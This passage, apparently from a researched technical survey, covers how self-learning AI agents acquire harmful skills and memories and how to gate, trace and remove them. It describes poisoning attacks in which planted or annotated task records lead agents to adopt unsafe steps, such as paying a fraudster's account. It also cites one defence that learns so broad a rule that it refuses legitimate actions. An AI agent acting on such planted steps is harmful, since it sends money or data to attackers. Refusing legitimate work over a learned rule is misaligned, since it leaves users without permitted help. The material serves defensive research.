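The team tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-writing methods, all on one model. Each sequence had nine harmful and nine harmless tasks, followed by three harmless tasks in a new session that kept only the skills. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session. Learning raised success on harmless tasks in 15 combinations but also raised harm on the harmful tasks in 17, so success rates alone would not reveal the danger. Few real agents would learn from a history that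 is half harmful, so these results show that harm can carry over but don't establish how often it would.

### How Verifier-as-Gatekeeper works

Shang and colleagues propose Verifier-as-Gatekeeper, which holds each new skill apart until it passes a series of checks.

1. **Hold.** The software stores the new skill in a "Cold" tier, where the agent can't see it.
2. **Format check.** A fixed program confirms that the skill has all the required fields, such as a name and a condition for its use.
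3. **Replay.** The agent attempts a set of held-out tasks, meaning tasks it does not learn from, with and without the new skill. The skill passes if the success rate is at least as high with it.
4. **Model review.** A language model looks for invented facts, contradictions with existing skills and unsafe operations. A skill that passes all three checks moves to the "Warm" tier, which the agent still can't see.
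5. **Joint selection.** Starting with an empty set, the software adds the Warm skill that most improves success on the held-out tasks, then repeats this until no remaining skill helps. The chosen skills become "Hot", and the agent loads them.

The last step is needed because skills can be harmless alone and harmful together. One invoice skill might tell the agent to pay on arrival, and another to hold all payments until Friday. If *g* is the change in the success rate when the software adds skills to the library, then two skills *a* and *b* conflict when

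*g*(*a*) ≥ 0 and *g*(*b*) ≥ 0, but *g*(*a* and *b* together) < 0.

The replay measures behaviour directly but imprecisely. With only 14 held-out tasks, the result of a single task changes the success rate by about seven percentage points, so chance can make a useful skill fail or a slightly harmful one pass.

### Results with and without the gate

Shang and colleagues ran five rounds of learning on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark in which agents work at the command line and a program checks the result. With three hand-written skills and no learning, the agent solved 46% of the tasks.

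| Round | Solved, every skill admitted | Skills loaded | Solved, with the gate | Skills loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 35 | 52% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 68 | 58% | 15 |
| 3 | 62% | 105 | 62% | 25 |
| 4 | 52% | 141 | 68% | 30 |
| 5 | 50% | 179 | 72% | 37 |

The agent with the gate improved in every round and used about a fifth as many skills as the agent without it, which improved and then lost most of the gain. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) also found that agents don't improve steadily with extra rounds.

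The 72% is probably too high, because the agent was tested on the same 50 tasks it had learned from. On 25 separate tasks, the gated skills raised the number solved from 8 (32%) to 11 (44%). On 200 tasks from another benchmark, the agent solved 69.0% with the gated library and 65.5% with the ungated one, a difference of seven tasks that could easily be due to chance.

Removing the replay cut the final result on the 50 tasks from 72% to 62%. Removing joint selection cut it to 64%, removing the model review to 68%, and removing the format check to 70%. The last drop is a single task, so it only weakly supports Shang and colleagues' claim that no check can replace another. They tested only skills that went wrong by accident, with no attacker.

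### What remains after a bad skill is deleted

Shang and colleagues also tried repairing the ungated library after round 5. They deleted eight skills they had identified as harmful, and the share of tasks solved rose from 50% to 52%, a gain of one task. They then deleted every skill written while one of those eight was in use. This recovered 6.7 of the 12.3 percentage points lost since the peak.

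The likely reason is that the model reads existing skills when it writes new ones, so bad advice can spread to skills that don't mention its source. In one case, a faulty skill for resolving conflicts between versions of code led to two more, on merging and reordering changes. The team deleted the first skill, but the other two remained and the agent kept failing four of seven related tasks.

Restoring a saved copy of the round 3 library would bring back its performance but discard everything learned since, so Shang and colleagues overstate the damage when they call it irreversible. The library's size may also explain part of the loss, since 171 skills remained after the first deletion, compared with 105 at the peak.

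Deleting the original task records may not help either. In *SkillJack*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) planted harmful records and let two systems turn them into skills. One system, tested on 25 tasks, chose a skill that broke the safety policy in 10 tasks while the records existed and in 8 after they were deleted. The test measured only which skills the system chose, without carrying out the harmful actions. *EvoMAL* (2026) reports that coding agents read planted skills and wrote malicious ones of their own, which outlasted the originals.

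### Requiring support from different sources

*When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines an attacker who can add task records to a shared pool but can't edit the skills written from them. The attacker's records make an unwanted step look like a useful habit. When three of the 30 records in a batch were the attacker's, the step appeared in the new skill in 546 of 600 trials on SkillClaw and 369 of 600 on Trace2Skill.

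Repetition mattered more than the attacker's share of the pool. In a smaller test on SkillClaw with 30 records, one planted record succeeded in 5 of 25 trials, two in 21 and three in all 25. Three planted records among 100 succeeded in 22 of 25. The trials checked only the skill's text, without running the unwanted step, and SkillClaw's optional quality checks were off.

Chen and colleagues propose a provenance-diversity gate, which checks who supplied the evidence for a new skill before promoting it. The supporting records must come from at least three users and three clusters. A cluster is a group of records that seem to share an origin, such as records from several accounts run by one person. The gate also rejects a skill if most of its evidence comes from one source, and penalises records with very similar wording.

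In the pilot, all 25 candidate skills contained the unwanted step, and each drew its attack evidence from a single cluster. The gate rejected all 25, which had all been admitted without it. This follows from the rule, which requires evidence from three clusters. The pilot covered only one kind of unwanted step and took the grouping of records as given, although grouping is the hard part in practice.

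The gate also accepted the only harmless candidate in the pilot, which had support from five varied sessions. One acceptance is almost no evidence about the rate of false rejections, because a gate that wrongly rejected 95% of good skills would still accept a single good one one time in 20.

An attacker with three accounts that nobody connects could meet the user and cluster requirements with three records. Without the gate, attacks with three records succeeded every time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that coordinated fake users may look diverse. The rule can also block what the agent learns from honest specialists. If only one employee handles customs invoices, the agent could never promote what it learned from that employee's work.

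### When later runs seem to confirm a bad skill

Suppose a skill tells the purchasing agent to take account numbers from the newest invoice. Three employees use the agent the following week, and it follows the skill each time. The next batch then holds three records of this behavior, each from a different user. The gate could count them as independent support, although all three runs followed the same instruction.

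Chen and colleagues raise this problem but did not measure it, because they stopped their experiments after one round of learning. They suggest recording which version of a skill guided each run and testing the agent without the skill. The software could then exclude runs that used a skill from the evidence for that skill. GovMem applies a similar idea to memories by grouping observations that share an earlier event.

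Verifier-as-Gatekeeper is less exposed to this error because its replay compares results with and without a skill instead of counting how often the agent has used it. *Skill-V* (2026) uses the outcomes of later runs to test skills already in the library and to correct rules that are too broad. This works only if the outcome reveals the problem. For example, a payment to a fraudster may look like a completed task until the real supplier complains.

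### Success that teaches the wrong lesson

Checks on outcomes are weakest when every record is genuine and every task succeeded. Suppose three suppliers changed banks, an employee confirmed each change by telephone, and the agent correctly paid the account on each supplier's newest invoice. If the agent then writes a skill that includes "pay the account on the newest invoice" but omits the telephone call, following that skill will also send payments to the accounts on forged invoices.

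*SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can encourage this kind of mistake. The attacker could select 15 records of the agent's runs and attach notes on why they had succeeded, but could not change the runs, their results or the skill. In every record selected, the agent had completed its task correctly and a particular behaviour was right in its context. The skill-writing system then turned that behaviour into a general rule.

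The attack success rate ranged from 17.9% to 95.7% across three kinds of task and two skill-writing systems. In the worst case, accuracy at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing fell from 78.6% to 3.8%. The attacks in these tests caused wrong answers, not stolen data or money.

Choosing and annotating the records that an agent learns from requires more access than most outsiders have. The notes caused much of the damage in a test of logical inference on one of the two systems, where accuracy was 24% under the full attack and 96% when the attacker left them out. On code writing, removing the notes raised accuracy only from 44.1% to 45.2%. Ignoring contributors' notes would therefore be a sensible but incomplete precaution.

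A genuine experience can also make an agent too cautious. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that correctly blocks a real attack but learns such a broad rule from it that it later refuses legitimate actions.

### What each gate would catch

No published test appears to run both gates against the same attacks. The table shows what their designs imply.

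| Problem | Verifier-as-Gatekeeper | Provenance-diversity gate |
|---|---|---|
| A skill makes the agent fail more tasks | Caught if the held-out tasks reveal it | Missed if enough users support it |
| Two harmless skills conflict | Caught if the held-out tasks reveal it | Missed |
| One contributor plants a harmful step that doesn't affect task success | Depends on the model review | Caught if the records are grouped correctly |
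| Several accounts that seem unrelated plant the same step | Depends on the model review | Missed |
| Honest successes from many users lead to a rule that is too broad | Caught only if a held-out task exposes the error | Missed |

Verifier-as-Gatekeeper relies on its model review to catch a planted step that leaves task success unchanged, and Ying and colleagues' results suggest that this review may be weak. On one of their systems, a language model flagged all the planted records but only 44% of the skills made from them. On the other, it flagged 98.5% of the records but only 11.4% of the skills. This larger drop is harder to interpret because each record produced about four skills, some of which may not have contained the harmful step. Screening the records as well as the finished skill would improve the chance of catching the step.

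Using both gates would close some of these gaps, since a lone attacker would have to get past the source check and a non-malicious but useless skill would have to pass the replay. The rule about the newest invoice could still pass both, because several employees' records support it, it reads like ordinary advice, and it works on every held-out task with a genuine invoice.

The replay could catch that rule if the held-out tasks included a forged invoice and counted refusing to pay it as success. It might also catch the most damaging SkillPoison cases, because a fall in accuracy from 78.6% to 3.8% would be obvious on similar held-out tasks. A rule that fails only in rare situations is harder to detect, because someone has to think of those situations to test for them.

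The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends that skills retain their preconditions, scope, safety constraints and sources. The invoice skill, for example, would still require the telephone call before the agent uses a new account number.

SafeEvolve, Mao and colleagues' defence, tries to repair skills that are unsafe or too broad. One component marks risky passages, and another can delete or narrow them but can't add text. It also factors in each skill's risk when choosing which ones to load, and retires skills after repeated harmful outcomes. In tests on OpenClaw, SafeEvolve cut harm in the new session from 21.3% to 4.0%, but also reduced success on harmless tasks. A version that replayed harmless tasks before accepting a repair kept success within 1.3 percentage points of the undefended system, while harm fell to 5.3%. SafeEvolve can't restore a condition that a skill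 never recorded, so it could restrict or remove the invoice rule but could not add the missing telephone call.

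## What the checks cost and how to remove what gets past them

SafeEvolve reduced harm but succeeded less often on harmless tasks, which make up nearly all of a purchasing agent's work. A check's drawbacks affect a firm every day, but the firm benefits only when someone attacks. In *The Price of Safety*, Pritom Bhowmik measured the everyday drawbacks of four memory defences when no attack was under way.

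### Four defences on ordinary conversations

The test used the first 150 messages of five long conversations from LoCoMo, a memory benchmark. The agent got 200 questions about what the speakers had said, plus 55 whose answers were not in the conversations. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the memories, answered the questions and ran both model-based defences. Bhowmik ran every condition three times. Accuracy in the table covers only the 200 answerable questions.

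| Defence | What it does | Change in accuracy | Extra tokens | Harmless items withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanitization | Blocks messages that match any of eight patterns typical of injections | +0.7 points | 0% | None |
| Provenance check | Blocks messages that did not come from the user | +0.8 points | 0% | None |
| Anomaly detection | A model judges each message before the agent saves anything from it | +4.7 points | 1.5% | 0.4% of messages |
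| Reranker | A model judges each retrieved memory and drops those it distrusts | +0.6 points | 3.0% | 2.2% of retrieved memories |
| All four | | +4.7 points | 4.5% | 0.4% of messages and 1.3% of retrieved memories |

No defence detectably reduced accuracy, but with margins of error between 2.4 and 4.6 points, the test could easily miss a loss of one or two points. Bhowmik doesn't count the 4.7-point gains as a benefit. Anomaly detection blocked one message in each of three conversations, which changed the memories the agent wrote afterwards. Accuracy differences can also arise by chance, since accuracy on one conversation moved by 9 points under the provenance check even though it blocked nothing.

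The zeros for the provenance check don't measure how much origin labels can hurt an agent's performance. LoCoMo doesn't record where messages came from, so the software treated them all as the user's and the check could never fire. In Karunanidhi's test, the agent lost nearly all its accuracy when the true evidence was labeled untrusted.

Because the agent retrieves ten memories for each question, the reranker's 2.2% drop rate affects a much larger share of questions. If the drops were independent, 1 − 0.978¹⁰, or 20%, of questions would lose at least one memory. The measured share was 14.9%. A review of 50 drops found a reason in the text for only two. Another 26 removed a memory relevant to the question, though only three of those turned a correct answer into a wrong one. Accuracy therefore doesn't show how much evidence the agent is missing, which matters more when a single memory holds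 the supplier's account number. The reranker was given neither the question nor the original message. Bhowmik suggests supplying both, which would use more tokens.

An earlier version of the study reported a 4.4-point loss from the reranker, but it used GPT-4o-mini to answer in the reranker condition and Gemini in the baseline. The change of model alone accounted for 2.9 of those points, so a fair comparison requires the same model for a defence and its baseline.

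Checks can hurt performance much more in agents that use tools. Bhowmik cites a result from AgentDojo in which a detector's false positives cut GPT-4o's success on harmless tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

### A fair scorecard

A firm could stop all fraudulent payments by blocking every payment, and this would look like a perfect defence if judged only by attack success rate. The table shows how two useless policies would score on five measures.

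| Measure | How to calculate it | Refuse all new content | Admit all new content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Successful attacks divided by attempts | 0% | As high as with no defence |
| Utility retained | Accuracy with the defence divided by normal accuracy, measured with and without an attack | Near zero on tasks that need new information | 100% without an attack |
| False positive rate | Harmless items flagged divided by all harmless items | 100% | 0% |
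| Delay | Time from a harmless item's arrival to its first permitted use | Never usable | None |
| Human confirmations | Requests to a person per 100 tasks | None | None |

Each policy is perfect on at least two measures, so a defence has to be measured on all five. Improving one measure can worsen another. For example, sending doubtful items to an employee instead of rejecting them lowers the false positive rate but adds delay and confirmations.

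The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of measures. Tests based only on old facts would have missed the harm done by MemPoison's RejectAll control. Lin and colleagues propose setting a minimum acceptable score before the test, higher than the agent's score without memory. Suppose the purchasing agent completes 90% of its tasks normally, 40% without memory and 45% with a defence. It keeps half its normal completion rate, but only 5 of the 50 percentage points that memory added.

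Delay should be measured under load as well as in quiet periods. When Xu and colleagues checked documents before showing them in their vector-store tests, clean documents were delayed by 0.62 seconds if the verifier kept up and by about ten times as long if it had a backlog.

### Why deleting the supplier note is not enough

Suppose the real supplier complains that it hasn't been paid, and the firm discovers that its agent sent the money to the account from the web page. An employee deletes the note, but the false account number may still be in several other places.

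| What remains | Why deleting the note doesn't remove it |
|---|---|
| The agent's weekly summary | The agent wrote the number into a separate entry |
| The supplier's description in a graph | The software merged the number with other facts |
| A skill for paying invoices | The agent learned to use the new account |
| Another agent's memory | That agent saved its own copy |
| The database and search index | Some software hides deleted data without erasing it |
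| Last night's backup | It preserves the note as it was |

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, measured how often such copies survive. They planted 71 secrets, such as door codes, in ten LoCoMo conversations, and Qwen2.5-7B wrote summaries and facts from each session. The model copied 60 of the secrets exactly into at least one summary or fact. After ordinary deletion of the original messages, someone with all the files could still recover information about 70 secrets. Encrypting each item with its own key and destroying the keys of the deleted messages still left 67 exposed, because the model's copies had separate keys.

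The study concerns privacy, and a thief who reads the files has more access than an agent searching its memory. The 60 exact copies are more relevant to poisoning, because the agent could retrieve them in normal use. Ameur and colleagues also found that Mem0 2.2.1 writes a memory's old text into a history table when the memory is deleted.

### From the payment back to the web page

Recovery in the supplier case would take five steps.

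1. **Contain.** The firm hides the note from searches and blocks payments to the false account.
2. **Trace.** An investigator works back from the payment to the memories the agent had retrieved, and from those to the web page.
3. **List.** The software finds everything derived from the page, including summaries, index entries, skills and copies in other agents' stores.
4. **Withdraw or roll back.** The firm removes those items or restores an earlier state of the memory.
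5. **Test.** Someone checks that the false number no longer affects the agent and that honest memories still work.

Tracing is easiest if the software logged which memories the agent retrieved before it paid. The investigator can then remove one memory at a time and repeat the request in a test system, much as Gao and colleagues did with planted fragments. If the same false number appears in several memories, removing any one of them may change nothing, so the investigator has to remove them in groups.

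The RAGForensics method traces a harmful answer to the passages in a document collection that caused it. Lin and colleagues cite it as evidence that tracing is feasible when the collection doesn't change, but they give no accuracy figure.

Ameur and colleagues compared two ways of tracking which items a memory was derived from. The first records everything in the model's context as a parent of the new memory. The second records only the three context items with the closest embeddings as likely parents. After the original messages containing the 71 secrets and all their recorded descendants were made unreadable, the topics of 13 secrets were still readable in other memories under the second method, compared with none under the first.

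The complete rule also removes many harmless memories, for the same reason that least-trusted labels spread too widely. If a memory draws on *f* messages and the firm withdraws a random share *p* of all messages, the memory survives with probability of about

(1 − *p*)ᶠ.

A summary based on 100 messages has a 37% chance of surviving the withdrawal of 1% of messages. In the tests with Qwen2.5-7B, withdrawing 1% erased 73.0% of derived memories when the model summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it summarised four messages at a time. With whole sessions, a score for how well answers matched the correct ones fell from 27.8 to 13.8, then returned to 27.9 after the model rewrote the lost memories from the remaining messages. Lin and colleagues report a fall from 31.8 to only 30.7 with four-message windows. Writing memories from small windows therefore makes later repairs much less work.

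### Withdrawing items or restoring an earlier state

Three kinds of record support the fourth step.

| Record | What it contains | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versioned snapshot | The whole memory at one moment | A return to the state before the false note | Loses honest entries saved since |
| Write log | Every addition, change and deletion, in order | Rebuilding the memory without the false note | The rebuilt memory may differ in other ways |
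| Lineage record | The parents of each item | Removing only the affected items | Misses unrecorded links or includes too many items |

A write log can restore exact entries only if it contains the text the agent saved. Processing the old conversations again can produce different entries. Bhowmik found that two memory stores built from the same conversation on different days matched on at most 47 of 150 messages. Mem0 included the current date in its instructions to the model, and the hosted model also changed during the project.

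Lineage records let the firm choose how much to withdraw. In tests by Xu and colleagues, withdrawing by source, by ingestion batch and by individual item all removed the poison completely. Collateral removal of clean content was about 83% by source, 43% by batch and zero by item. Withdrawing single items is best if the firm knows exactly which ones are bad. If a fraudster controlled a whole website, withdrawing everything from it would be safer.

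Restoring a snapshot can bring deleted poison back. If the firm deletes the note on Friday and restores Thursday's backup on Monday, the false number returns. The restored memory should therefore be

restored memory = *P*(snapshot),

where *P* removes everything the firm has deleted since the snapshot and applies current access rules. Xu and colleagues recommend keeping markers for withdrawn items for as long as any snapshot or export contains them.

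Skills need the same treatment, since a deleted skill's content can remain in other skills that the agent wrote while using it. Lin and colleagues describe a system from Zep that links each part of a skill to the task records supporting it. If one of those records is deleted, the system withdraws the dependent skills from search until they are repaired. Other agents' stores are harder to clean, because a lineage record in one store is useful elsewhere only if the other agents kept the original item's identifier.

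None of these records can reverse a payment. The firm has to contact its bank separately.

### How well agents repair their own memory

*MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested repair in 24 combinations of agent software, memory software and model. In one example, which resembles the supplier note, an agent reads payment instructions valid only until 30 June, saves them without the date and uses them in July to pay an obsolete account.

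The benchmark has 310 cases. In each case where the bad content had entered memory, the team gave the agent the same neutral request, without identifying the bad entry. They then compared the stored memory before and after the repair and ignored the agent's own claims of success.

On average, agents removed or neutralised the bad content in 86.3% of cases, but kept all the required harmless memories in only 62.5%. They did both in 56.1%. Most failed repairs therefore dealt with the bad content but damaged required harmless memories.

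Results varied even with the same memory software. With A-MEM, one of the four memory options, 88% to 93% of repairs succeeded on OpenClaw and 21% to 49% on HERMES. A firm would need to test its own combination.

### Testing that the effect is gone

A search for the false account number would miss a skill that contains only the instruction "use the account on the newest invoice", so the firm should also ask the agent to prepare a payment in a test system. Lin and colleagues recommend asking direct, reworded and indirect questions, spreading some questions over several turns, and checking later sessions and whether the content enters memory again.

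Testers should ask the same questions before the deletion. If the agent doesn't give the false number while the note is still there, its not giving the number afterwards is no evidence that the deletion worked. A second comparison, with an agent that never saw the note, helps separate the effect of leftover content from mistakes the model would make anyway.

Even if 60 independent questions all produce safe answers, the true failure rate could be about 5%. The fraudulent web page may also remain online, so the agent could read it and save the account number again. The firm can prevent this by blocking the page and the number.

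### Keeping evidence and deleting personal data

The records that help a firm recover can also preserve personal data. If a supplier's employee asks the firm to delete her telephone number, deleting only her original message would leave any copies in snapshots, write logs and summaries.

LinEra, Ameur and colleagues' system, uses encryption to remove a message together with every memory derived from it. It computes each derived memory's key from its parents' keys and a secret value specific to that memory. To remove a message, the software changes its master secret so that it can no longer produce the message's key. This also makes the derived memories unreadable, including old copies in backups. In the test with 71 secrets, an attacker with all the files and current keys recovered none.

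The guarantee doesn't cover a copy that left the system before the deletion, or another message that independently contains the same number. Deletion also makes investigation harder, because the firm can no longer read the deleted message if it later suspects that the message was part of an attack.

LinEra leaves each item's size, creation time and links to other items readable. Someone with the files could learn that a deleted item had five descendants, but not what it said. Lin and colleagues note that lineage records don't need to keep the deleted text, and that any remaining audit data must still follow the deletion policy. A firm could keep random identifiers, links and times while removing names, email addresses and content. It should also remove ordinary content hashes of short items, because anyone can hash every possible telephone number and look for a match.

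Deciding how long to keep snapshots is harder. Deleting them after 30 days removes personal data sooner, but if the supplier note goes unnoticed for 60 days, the firm will have no snapshot from before it arrived.
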